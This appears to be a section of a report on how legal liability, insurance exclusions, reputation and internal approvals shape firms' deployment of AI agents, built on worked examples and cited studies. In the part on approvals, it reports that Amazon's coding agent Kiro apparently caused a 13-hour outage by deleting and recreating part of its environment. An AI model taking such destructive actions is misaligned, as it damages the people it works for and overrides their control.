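Suppose a bank would have to spend $120,000 to install an agent and could never recover the money. The agent would earn $50,000 a year for the next five years and then be obsolete. If the bank knows liability will cost it $20,000 a year, it makes $30,000 by starting now and nothing by starting next year, so it starts now.

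Suppose the law is unsettled. In a year, a court will decide whether firms like this bank owe nothing or $40,000 a year, and the ruling will also apply to harm already done. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average cost is still $20,000 a year. But if the bank waits for the ruling, it can choose to install the agent only if it would owe nothing.

| Liability cost | Average profit from starting now | Average profit from waiting a year |
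|---|---|---|
| $20,000 a year, known in advance | $30,000 | $0 |
| $0 or $40,000 a year, decided next year | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| The same, but victims collect in only one case out of four | $105,000 | $60,000 |

The bank now prefers to wait. The deployer in the last row has no reason to, because even the bad ruling would cost it only $10,000 a year on average, and it would install the agent whatever the court decided. Legal uncertainty can therefore delay a firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes without slowing one that expects to avoid paying for most of it.

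Some firm also has to be the defendant in the case that settles the law. If starting now gave the bank a 10% chance of being that defendant and paying $300,000 in legal fees, its average profit from starting now would drop to zero. Its competitors would learn how the law applies without paying those fees. If every firm waits for another to go first, there may be no case to settle the law.

Uncertainty causes less delay when a firm can back out cheaply. If the bank could rent the agent by the month, with nothing to install, it would start now and stop if the costs ever exceeded the earnings. Competition also shortens the wait. In the second row of the table, the bank gains only $10,000 by waiting, so it would start now if it expected to lose more than that in business to competitors.

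Courts may also treat new technology more harshly than old technology. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, cite an experiment in which judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to newer ones with uncertain risks, even when the newer ones were safer on average. A firm that expects this has another reason to let others deploy new technology first.

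### Hospitals and electronic records

American hospitals provide the best evidence that legal exposure delays the adoption of a useful technology. *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) tracked whether 3,712 of them adopted electronic medical records between 1994 and 2007.

Electronic records can protect a hospital in court by showing that staff followed the rules, but they can also provide evidence against it. In one case, surgery left a patient quadriplegic, and the lawsuit at first focused on the surgeon. Then the patient's lawyers obtained the records. A time stamp cast doubt on whether the anaesthetist had been present for the whole operation, and the focus of the lawsuit shifted to the anaesthetist.

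During those years, 13 states introduced rules at different times that made it easier to obtain electronic documents before trial. Miller and Tucker could therefore compare adoption in the same state before and after its rule, using the other states to account for nationwide trends. In an average year, 3.3% of the hospitals that still lacked electronic records adopted them. The rules lowered that figure by 1.1 percentage points, or one-third. If both rates held steady for five years, about 15% of hospitals would adopt without a rule and between 10% and 11% with one. Hospitals with a rule would take another two and a half years to reach 15%.

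Something else that changed in those states at the same time could explain the result. Miller and Tucker traced the rules mainly to lawsuits in the financial industry, so hospitals probably didn't bring them about. They found no significant effect when they reran the analysis as if each rule had arrived one, two or three years earlier, which suggests that adoption wasn't already falling before the rules took effect. Controlling for malpractice reforms and privacy laws made little difference. An earlier draft, *Electronic Discovery and Electronic Medical Records* (Miller and Tucker, 2009), used the size of each state's financial industry to predict where rules would appear, and got a larger but less precise estimate.

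Hospitals in these states also bought fewer systems for entering doctors' orders, which, like medical records, leave evidence about patient care, but they did not buy significantly less financial or business software. A shortage of money or a general wariness of new software would be expected to reduce purchases of every kind. The effect on medical records was also about 50% larger in states where payouts for the relevant kinds of malpractice were well above average. These findings point to fear of lawsuits, though Miller and Tucker acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the publicity surrounding them.

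Smaller hospitals reacted most strongly, and for larger ones the effect was not statistically significant. This doesn't fit the simple story that firms with the most to lose hold back the most. Miller and Tucker suspect the reason is the fixed cost of having lawyers and IT staff who can handle electronic evidence. The data left out hospitals with fewer than 100 beds unless they belonged to a larger system, so "smaller" is relative. If fixed legal costs matter this much, a medium-sized firm may be more hesitant about agents than a technology giant.

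An agent's logs can be even more detailed than a medical record. They may show every command the agent ran, when it ran and which employee approved it. A plaintiff's lawyer could search them for the moment when a warning appeared and somebody clicked "approve" anyway. The same logs could also clear a firm that had supervised its agent well. Keeping no logs is a poor way to avoid liability, at least for makers in Europe, because of the rule on missing evidence. The hospital study probably understates the total effect of liability on agents. The rules it examined changed only how easily patients could prove a mistake, but an agent can also make new mistakes of its own.

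### Medical devices and their suppliers

Liability can also slow firms down by driving away their suppliers. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines what happened after Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients with faulty implants could no longer get much money from Vitek, so many sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied one of the materials. Other suppliers, fearing similar lawsuits, withdrew from the whole implant market.

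Patenting of implants then fell by 36% relative to other medical devices, even though the study left out jaw and breast implants, the two products at the centre of the lawsuits. Implant patenting by American firms also fell relative to that by foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. A general loss of demand for implants is therefore an unlikely explanation. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not measurably decline. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

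Galasso and Luo think the same thing could happen in AI, where many start-ups depend on a few large suppliers and might go bankrupt after a serious accident. If a reckless start-up can't pay for the harm its agent caused, victims have good reason to sue the company that supplied the model. The supplier might then restrict the riskiest uses for everyone, including careful firms. The comparison is imperfect, because DuPont earned very little of its revenue from implants and so lost little by leaving the market, whereas a company whose main business is AI models has much more to lose by withdrawing them.

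Lawsuits against the makers themselves seem to do less lasting damage. Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a major lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of new products in the same category. Other firms in that category also slowed down, but by less. The effect didn't spread to other categories and disappeared soon after the lawsuit ended. The devices that firms introduced during and after litigation were also safer than earlier ones.

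Part of the slowdown comes from a perverse incentive to delay improvements. A plaintiff may present a new design as evidence that the old one was defective, so lawyers advise firms to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit. A company might hesitate to fix an agent for the same reason.

Liability can even encourage innovation. Galasso and Luo describe a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, which found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research, though this is only a correlation. Galasso and Luo's own earlier work is stronger evidence because it looked at changes in the law. When states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, patenting of medical devices fell. Doctors who worry about lawsuits apparently want safer equipment, which creates demand for new devices. Hospitals that worry about being sued over agents might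 likewise create a market for safer ones. But these studies measure invention, and a firm can invest heavily in a safer agent while delaying its deployment.

### Useful caution and wasteful delay

Liability is meant to cause some of this delay. In the earlier example, the solvent firm waited 15.5 months, and starting sooner to keep up with careless competitors would have left the public worse off.

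American law may even let careful firms start too early, because a negligence rule doesn't prevent excess activity unless a court decides that deploying an unreliable agent was itself careless. Gaps in the European directive have a similar effect. A maker whose agents mostly damage other companies' computers faces little liability under it.

Delay is wasteful when it comes from legal fees or from waiting for someone else's test case, since neither makes the agent safer. Delay can also lead to deaths. In their 2009 draft, Miller and Tucker cite their own finding that deaths among newborns fell when hospitals adopted electronic records, so rules that slowed adoption may have done serious harm. They stop short of concluding that courts should ignore electronic evidence, because it may also help identify negligent doctors. For implants, Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the missing devices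 at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they don't subtract the injuries that caution may have prevented.

Firms also wait too long when much of the benefit goes to other people. Herbosch argues this about early versions of AI products, which may be worth more to society than to the companies that sell or use them. The argument is especially strong for defenders. If a hospital's security agent wrongly shuts down the records server, the cause is obvious and logged in detail. If the hospital waits to deploy an agent and thieves steal the records, it will probably owe the patients nothing, given Murphy and Stone's point about breached firms. The law gives defenders more reason to fear a mistaken shutdown than a break-in that an agent could have stopped.

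Legal exposure probably slows established organisations, and the hospital study suggests that the effect can be large. But the evidence comes from medical records and devices, and nobody has yet measured the effect for agents. Hospitals in the states with the new rules still adopted electronic records at about two-thirds of the usual pace, so fear of lawsuits better explains why a firm would delay using agents for a few years than why it would refuse to use them at all.

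## What insurance changes

A firm that can pay for its accidents may hold back from deploying agents because one accident could take everything it owns. Liability insurance replaces that unlikely but ruinous loss with a premium the firm can budget for. Whether this helps careful firms more than careless ones depends on which firms buy the insurance and how much the insurer knows about them.

### How a premium can bring deployment forward

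In the earlier timing example, the chance that an agent does $1,000,000 of harm on a job starts at 24% and halves every six months, and each job earns $40,000. A solvent firm that cares only about average profit starts using the agent after 15.5 months, when the chance has fallen to 4%. Now consider a firm that owns exactly $1,000,000 and has a risk-averse owner, whose satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth. Without insurance, this owner waits 19.9 months, until the chance is about 2.4%.

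If an insurer covers the whole loss and charges only what it expects to pay out, the owner can start after 15.5 months. Real insurers also charge for their expenses and for the capital they must hold against bad years. If that adds 25% to the premium, the owner starts after 17.4 months, still sooner than without insurance. Full cover stops bringing the date forward once the increase reaches about two-thirds.

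Insurance helps less when the law is unsettled. The bank in the earlier example waited a year for a court ruling because it could then install the agent only if the ruling was favourable. An insurer could take over the liability for its average cost, $20,000 a year, but the bank would still make $30,000 on average by starting now and $40,000 by waiting. Insurers also dislike this kind of risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single ruling can raise an insurer's expected losses on every similar policy at once.

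### Rewarding care, or weakening it

An insurer that can see how careful its customers are can charge the careful ones less. In the earlier example, $20,000 of testing and human checks cut the chance of $1,000,000 of harm from 6% to 1%. The insurer would charge a careful firm about $10,000 and a careless one about $60,000. Spending $20,000 on care saves $50,000 in premiums, so the insured firm takes care. Shavell proves more generally that when insurers observe care, customers who buy cover buy it in full and take the efficient level of care.

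Trout and colleagues give a real example from anaesthesia. When malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthetists pooled their claims data and worked out which practices prevented accidents. Doctors who adopted those practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment and drugs presumably helped too, and the improvement took about two decades.

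If the insurer can't observe how much care a firm takes, it faces moral hazard, meaning that insured firms take less care because the insurer bears the loss. A fully insured firm whose premium is the same either way gains nothing by spending the $20,000 on care. The insurer expects this and charges everyone $60,000, which is more than the $40,000 the job is worth. One solution is to cover only part of the loss. If the firm pays the first $400,000 itself, care saves it 5% of that on average, or $20,000, which just covers its cost. Shavell finds that insurers who can't observe care sell incomplete cover like this, and that their customers generally still take less than the efficient level of care.

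### Who goes without

Poor injurers have little reason to buy insurance. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of liability. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for protection against the $70,000 that the person could never pay anyway.

Shavell shows that even people who dislike risk buy no cover if their assets are below a critical level. When the chance of an accident is fixed and the premium equals the expected payout, those above that level buy full cover. For an owner with the square-root preferences used above, the critical level works out as

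y = L/(2 − p)

where y is the owner's assets, L is the harm and p is the chance of an accident. For unlikely accidents, this is about half the harm. The person with $30,000 would therefore buy nothing, and would need a little over $50,000 to change their mind. People who care only about averages never insure against harm that exceeds their assets. When insurers can't observe care, cover is worth less to the buyer and the critical level rises.

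In Shavell's basic model, nobody buys insurance under a negligence rule, because taking proper care removes the liability. He notes that people who dislike risk might buy it if they weren't sure what a court would count as negligent. Firms using AI agents in the United States are in roughly that position, so careful firms there have a reason to insure.

Criminals are largely outside this market, and insurance can even help them. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse. They cite research suggesting that insurance against ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, has made the crime more profitable.

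### Exclusions available, filed and used

Most business insurance policies were written without AI agents in mind. Insurers call this silent cover, meaning a policy neither includes nor excludes losses caused by AI. The law firm Jones Day, which advises policyholders, argues in *"A-Eye" on Coverage* that many existing policies cover such losses and that courts should read any exclusions narrowly.

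American insurers can now exclude these losses using standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts policy language for much of the industry. Three of ISO's optional forms apply to general liability policies, which cover a business against claims for injuries and property damage. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy.

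| Exclusion | Policies it is for | Losses it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
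| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Losses from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone |

The ISO forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from the Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. An agent built around a language model easily fits this definition. Berkley's definition covers any machine that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which could include a spam filter.

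Insurers have been able to attach the ISO exclusion forms to policies since January 2026, and many have also filed exclusions with state regulators. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records by the end of July, up from zero in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force.

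A record in force means that an insurer may use the exclusion in that state, not that any customer's policy contains it. If each insurer filed one form in 49 states, fewer than 50 insurers could account for all 2,369 records. The count therefore doesn't support the title of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. The article does show that large insurers are interested, since Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed ISO forms or their own equivalents by April.

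Nobody seems to know how many policies contain the exclusions. A Verisk vice-president who helped write the forms said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, expects rapid adoption but thinks the extent may stay unclear until customers renew their policies. She adds that some insurers may leave the exclusions out because a policy that excludes AI is harder to sell, or may charge extra to cover the risk. In October the chief executive of Marsh, an insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

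When an insurer uses the broadest ISO form, even a small amount of AI use may trigger the exclusion. Trades Coverage's head of research gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply even though people did the rest of the job. It could also apply if the contractor had checked the estimate carefully.

### Policies written for AI

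A firm that loses silent cover can look for a policy that covers AI explicitly. Big "I" describes one from Testudo, a company that planned to sell through the Lloyd's of London insurance market. It covers customers' financial losses from AI errors, as well as injuries, property damage, copyright claims and leaked data. The policy is for businesses that use AI systems bought from others, and Testudo would not yet insure companies that sell AI systems or customise models for sale. Munich Re and Armilla also offer cover for generative AI, and the insurer CFC has added explicit AI wording to some existing policies.

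This market is still small. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial". Rosanes reported in August that contractors could not buy a replacement from a state-licensed ("admitted") insurer. By contrast, separate cyber policies were already on sale when ISO dealt with cyber risk in the same way. Cover for very large losses will take longer. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer companies billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030, but only if the insurers cooperate on data and standards.

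Insurance premiums often have little to do with how careful a company is. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, technology companies can add AI cover to an ordinary professional liability policy without anyone evaluating their models. The insurer sets the premium by revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, as it would for a company selling payroll software. Testudo advertises that it doesn't require invasive audits. Skipping them makes the policy easier to buy, but the insurer then has a harder time rewarding a firm for supervising its agents.

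Insurers have difficulty observing how careful a firm is, even when they try. An agent's measured error rate changes with the test, the model version and the business using it. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* adds that agents may behave differently on each run and that their records can be too incomplete to reconstruct what went wrong. A firm can also give its agent new permissions the week after the insurer's assessment.

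If insurers can't tell careful firms from careless ones, the careful ones may leave. Suppose half the customers in the worked example take care and half don't. An insurer that charged everyone the average would have to charge $35,000. A careful firm would then pay $55,000 in total for a job that earns $40,000, so it would drop out. With only careless customers left, the insurer would have to raise its price to $60,000, and they would leave too.

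Insurance prices rise further because many customers rely on the same suppliers. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. Insurers have to hold extra capital in case that happens, and they pass the cost on to their customers.

### The AIUC study

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 study by Trout and colleagues, is the most detailed account of silent cover for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, led the work. The study lists more than 30 authors, including one each from Anthropic and OpenAI and several from insurers and brokers. Only the lead author necessarily endorses every claim.

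Its best-known figure is that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk sits in silent cover. Trout and colleagues took this figure from a fact sheet by the insurance broker Aon, which employs three of them. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* both present it as the study's own finding. The study is mainly a review of existing research and a plan for the industry, and it did not examine a sample of policies to measure how much silent cover they contain.

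The study also cites a survey at Lloyd's in which nearly half of the underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and a separate Deloitte survey in which only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The contrast suggests that underwriters are too optimistic, though Lloyd's customers may be better run than the businesses Deloitte surveyed.

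About 60% of business leaders in another survey said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over worries about errors and malfunctions. Trout and colleagues write that it is "no coincidence" that over 90% of leaders in a different survey wanted insurance designed for generative AI, with more than two-thirds willing to pay at least 10% more for it. The first figure is good evidence that responsible firms hold back. It doesn't show that insurance would speed them up, because a firm may worry about errors that would damage its business even if nobody sued.

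AIUC's estimate that insurance could affect some $200 billion of American output over ten years is weaker still. It started from an International Monetary Fund forecast that depends on a score for how ready each country is for AI. AIUC assumed the American score, now 0.77, would be 0.71 if insurers did badly and 0.79 if they did well, then calculated the difference in output. The result follows from the assumed scores, so it is not evidence that insurance has an effect of that size.

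The study recommends that insurers exclude AI from older policies, sell dedicated cover instead and use technical standards to assess customers. AIUC would gain if businesses and insurers accepted this advice, because it sells both dedicated cover and certification against its own standard. The study discloses this conflict of interest where it compares AIUC's standard with others. Fortune (2025) also reports that one AIUC co-founder was an early employee of the AI developer Anthropic. Some people in the insurance industry think the warnings are overblown. However, the claim that many existing policies silently cover AI doesn't depend on AIUC, since Jones Day, whose clients want those policies to pay, also thinks they do.

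### Whether exclusions widen the gap

Exclusions seem likely to help careless actors get further ahead. A responsible firm that loses its cover has to buy a new policy, carry the risk itself or wait, while someone who never had insurance is unaffected. Trout and colleagues make part of this argument when they warn that exclusions leave businesses to fend for themselves.

The timing example shows how large the effect could be. It compares the cautious owner who has $1,000,000 with an equally cautious owner who has only $200,000 to lose and never buys insurance.

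| Insurance available to the richer firm | Richer firm starts after | Uninsured firm starts after |
|---|---|---|
| Silent cover that pays for everything | 0 months | 4.2 months |
| Cover priced at the expected loss | 15.5 months | 4.2 months |
| Cover priced 25% above the expected loss | 17.4 months | 4.2 months |
| None, because of an exclusion | 19.9 months | 4.2 months |

Replacing silent cover with an exclusion widens the gap, but the top row is a poor baseline. With full silent cover, the richer firm is as careless as the criminal in the earlier example. It deploys an agent that has a 24% chance of doing $1,000,000 of harm, because the insurer would pay and the premium doesn't depend on the agent. Most of the delay after an exclusion occurs because the firm must pay for its own accidents. Only the last 4.4 months occur because it can't buy a fairly priced policy.

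Actual silent cover is less generous than this. Policies have limits, customers usually pay the first part of a loss, and premiums tend to rise after a claim. A firm may also doubt that its insurer will pay for an accident that the policy doesn't mention. These would all make the firm wait longer than in the top row. Many small firms have ordinary business policies too, so an exclusion could slow some reckless users as well as responsible firms.

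Trout and colleagues accept that exclusions reduce moral hazard and call them a healthy correction. Nobody has measured whether firms with silent cover supervised their agents less, or whether firms that lost it delayed deployment. The theory suggests that exclusions do the most harm when careful firms can't buy a reasonably priced replacement, and American contractors are roughly in that position in 2026.

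### Requiring assets or insurance

Since poor injurers rarely buy insurance voluntarily, a government could require it or let only people with enough money take part in a risky activity. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two policies.

A minimum asset requirement keeps out the people with the least to lose, who would take the least care and are the most likely to take part when they shouldn't. It doesn't make those who remain more careful. It also excludes some poor people whose activity would be worthwhile even with their low level of care. In the worked example, a careless deployment does $60,000 of harm on average. A firm with $200,000 in assets should not deploy the agent carelessly for a job worth $40,000, but society would gain from even a careless deployment if the job were worth $70,000. An asset requirement of $500,000 would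 prevent both. Shavell finds that the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm, because asset requirements exclude some worthwhile activity.

Compulsory insurance makes people with few assets pay for more of the risk they create. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay only $1,000. With $500,000 of compulsory cover, the premium is $5,000. If the insurer can observe care, the person also has more reason to be careful, because cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability without insurance. Shavell proves that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement does more good than the best asset requirement.

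Compulsory insurance wrongly excludes people who can't afford the premium in advance. If full cover costs $10,000, someone with only $8,000 can't buy it, even though they might later earn $15,000 from the activity. This could affect a start-up that has a useful agent but no revenue yet.

Shavell concludes that an asset requirement may instead be the better policy when insurers can't observe care. In the worked example, a firm with $450,000 and no insurance takes care because its own money is at stake. If the law made it buy full cover at a flat premium, it would have no reason to take care. Paying the premium would also leave the firm with less to lose. Much of the AI insurance on sale in 2026 fits this case, so a law requiring full cover could make some firms less careful. An asset requirement has neither effect, but firms can move assets out of reach, as the taxi owners did.

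Both policies require the government to know who is running agents, as Texas knew who its licensed drillers were. They would therefore miss criminals, who don't apply for permission.

Even a criminal who complied with either requirement would have little reason to change. Having more assets makes little difference to someone whom victims almost never find. Insurance wouldn't change the criminal's incentives much either, because a liability insurer pays only when a victim has a claim against its customer. For a criminal who pays in one case out of 100, the fair premium for a careless deployment would be $600, the same amount the criminal expected to pay without insurance. Either requirement could therefore slow reckless small firms to closer to the pace of solvent ones, but it would also give criminals a longer lead over those small firms.

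## Reputation and internal approval

Liability insurance pays a firm's victims, but it can't bring back customers who no longer trust the firm. Reputation works like a deposit that a firm forfeits if it lets people down. An established firm expects years of future sales, and a serious failure puts some of them at risk. An unknown firm has few future sales to lose, and an anonymous criminal has no customers who could leave after learning whose agent did the damage.

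Reputation can make a firm careful even if the firm could never pay for the harm it might cause. In the earlier timing example, the solvent firm waited 15.5 months to deploy its agent and the firm with $200,000 waited 1.6. Suppose an accident would also make each firm lose customers worth $600,000 in future profit. The poorer firm now has $800,000 at stake and waits 13.6 months, while the solvent firm waits 19.6, so the lag falls from 13.9 months to 6. A new firm with $200,000 and no customers still waits only 1.6 months, so the poor firm with a good reputation behaves much more like the solvent firm than like the new one.

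Concern for reputation only restrains a firm if customers find out who caused the harm and care about it. The firm must also expect to stay in business under the same name.

### How much a firm's reputation is worth

Most of the evidence comes from event studies, which compare a firm's share price after bad news with the price expected without it. The largest losses follow fraud. In *The cost to firms of cooking the books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin examined all 585 firms that the US securities regulator pursued for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm. The reputational loss, from lost sales and costlier contracts and financing, was more than 7.5 times as large.

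In those cases, the firms had deceived their own investors. Firms seem to lose much less when they harm strangers. Armour, Mayer and Polo's *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* cites earlier studies that found small and statistically insignificant losses for wrongs against the public at large. One of them is Karpoff and Lott's *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (1993). A bank would then have much more to fear from an agent that loses its depositors' money than from one that damages a stranger's server.

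Data breaches fall somewhere in between, and studies disagree about them. *Security Breaches Don't Affect Stock Price* (2018), by the blogger Dissent, reports a study by Lange and Burger in which breached companies did 1.13% worse than their peers over three days but had caught up by the fourteenth day. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) examines 776 attacks on American companies between 2012 and 2022 and finds an average loss of $309 million on the day of the news. Companies lost more if major outlets covered the attack, if it was their first, or if they had stronger privacy protections. The last two results fit the idea of a bond, since a company with a clean record has more trust to lose.

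Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, studied the same years and are more sceptical. They found that share prices fell by about 0.89% on average, but the fall was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for incidents making share prices more volatile and for similar firms' shares moving together. Share prices still fell by 1.3% after data breaches and by 5.2% after incidents in the health sector, so a hospital company may have more reason to worry than most.

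Established firms don't necessarily lose the most. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) analysed 54 incidents that companies reported to the US regulator. Over about a week, shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49%, while shares in larger ones rose 0.43%. The sample is small, and Block didn't adjust for movements in the whole market, but the result suggests that a famous name can also protect a firm. A large company may have customers who can't easily leave and enough other business to absorb the damage.

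A company whose own AI fails has nobody else to blame, unlike a breached company, which is partly a victim. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that share prices fell, again more at small firms, with larger falls in recent years. Accuracy failures led to the largest falls, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. Investors seem to care most about whether the product works, which would make reputation a less reliable protection for third parties.

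### Reviews before purchase and before each action

For many firms, then, the measured losses are modest or brief. Firms may still delay deploying an agent because several people must each approve the decision.

Lohn argues that this bureaucracy gives attackers an advantage, because they often work in small groups with a lot of freedom. A defender may need approval to buy a tool and to hire someone to run it. Once the tool is running, staff may need permission to stop a program, wipe a compromised machine or even change a spam filter's settings. On a classified network, Lohn says, officials have to approve a defensive tool before anyone can install it, while an intruder can load an offensive one without approval.

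Reviews before purchase hold a firm back more when agents improve faster. Suppose purchasing, security and legal reviews take nine months in total, and agents' failures halve every six months, as in the earlier example. When the firm gets permission, the version it reviewed fails nearly three times as often as the one then on sale. Lohn suggests approving a whole product line in advance, so that new releases go straight into use. This saves time, but a release may have new faults that nobody has checked for.

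Security teams commonly require a human to approve each action an AI takes. In a survey for Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 70% of security professionals said AI could act in their operations centre only with human approval, and 14% said it could take some remedial actions by itself. Darktrace has an interest in the subject because it sells security products that act autonomously. Answers also differed by rank, with 18% of chief security officers reporting high autonomy, compared with 9% of threat analysts, who are closer to the work.

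Companies don't always put approvals in place before they deploy agents. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage at the company's cloud business by deleting and recreating part of its environment. After further outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon, however, blamed people for the cloud outages, and it told Fortune (2026) that it has no such approval rule and that only one of the later incidents involved AI. If the reports are right, one of the world's best-known companies gave an agent considerable freedom and tightened its controls only after outages.

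### Who gets the blame

A hospital has more legal reason to fear a mistaken shutdown by an agent than a break-in that the agent could have stopped. The official who approves the agent can also fear the shutdown more, because of the risk of blame. After a break-in, the criminals are the obvious culprits, and nobody can prove that the agent would have stopped them.

Suppose a hospital has a 10% chance of a break-in each year. An agent would prevent all break-ins but has a 2% chance of causing an equally damaging shutdown, so the hospital should deploy it. But if the official who makes the decision would be fired after any shutdown but after only one break-in in ten, deploying the agent raises their chance of losing the job from 1% to 2%. The official will prefer to wait unless more than one break-in in five would get them fired.

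Psychologists have found some support for this asymmetry. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found that people judge harm more harshly when somebody caused it than when somebody let it happen. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation, with a wide margin of error, and was larger for blame than for decisions. There were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that blame of an AI system's users depends more on how harmful the outcome seems, while blame of its developers depends largely on whether the system's decision seems fair. An official whose agent causes a large outage might therefore get little credit for having taken a reasonable risk.

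Other experiments found otherwise. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* found no difference in how moral, permissible or wrong participants judged action and inaction to be, though they rated the same choice as less moral when an AI made it. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which people held a human drone pilot far more responsible for cancelling a strike on a terrorist than for launching one that endangered a child. People may expect a pilot to act, and may expect the same of a security team.

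In these experiments, outsiders judged imaginary cases. Evidence from inside organisations concerns self-protection more broadly. *C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) surveyed 950 managers in a German public administration about "defensive" decisions, in which a manager knowingly picks a worse option for the organisation to avoid personal consequences. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year were defensive, and 80% admitted to at least one. Managers made more of these decisions in teams that responded to failure by looking for someone to blame. People probably underreport defensive decisions, so the true figures may be higher.

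A later experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave 315 managers in a large organisation different scenarios, and found that managers made more defensive decisions when people felt unsafe admitting mistakes and leaders lacked authenticity. The researchers estimated the missed opportunities at 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue. Nobody seems to have tested the choice between an autonomous agent and slower human work, but its outcome is uncertain and a failure is easy to blame on someone, and both features make defensive decisions likely.

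### Which checks are worth the delay

Some approvals prevent serious harm. A simple way to identify them is to compare the mistakes a reviewer catches with the cost of delaying all the correct actions. Ignoring the reviewer's wages, approval is worthwhile if

qcE > (1 − q)D

where q is the share of the agent's proposed actions that are wrong, c is the share of those that the reviewer catches, E is the cost of a wrong action and D is the cost of delaying a correct one.

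The following figures are invented. They assume that a reviewer catches 80% of the agent's mistakes.

| Proposed action | Share that are wrong | Cost of a wrong action | Cost of delay | Average saving from review | Average cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a machine | 5% | $50,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $950 |
| Wipe a machine, with a better agent | 1% | $50,000 | $1,000 | $400 | $990 |
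| Wipe a machine during a fast attack | 5% | $50,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $2,850 |
| Quarantine an email | 5% | $50 | $5 | $2 | $4.75 |

Requiring approval for every email quarantine was never worthwhile here. Requiring it for wiping machines made sense at first, but it becomes a habit if the rule stays in place after the agent improves, and the delay does more harm as attackers get faster. If the reviewer approves everything, c is zero and the check only adds delay.

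Kaspersky's *Is it possible to build a fully autonomous SOC?* describes security systems that follow this approach, adding background information to alerts and removing duplicates automatically but requiring a person's approval for actions that could disrupt a large part of the network. Similarly, sending the same questionnaire through three departments before a purchase mostly protects the people who signed it, whereas a review protects patients and customers if it checks which systems an agent can reach and whether staff can undo its actions.

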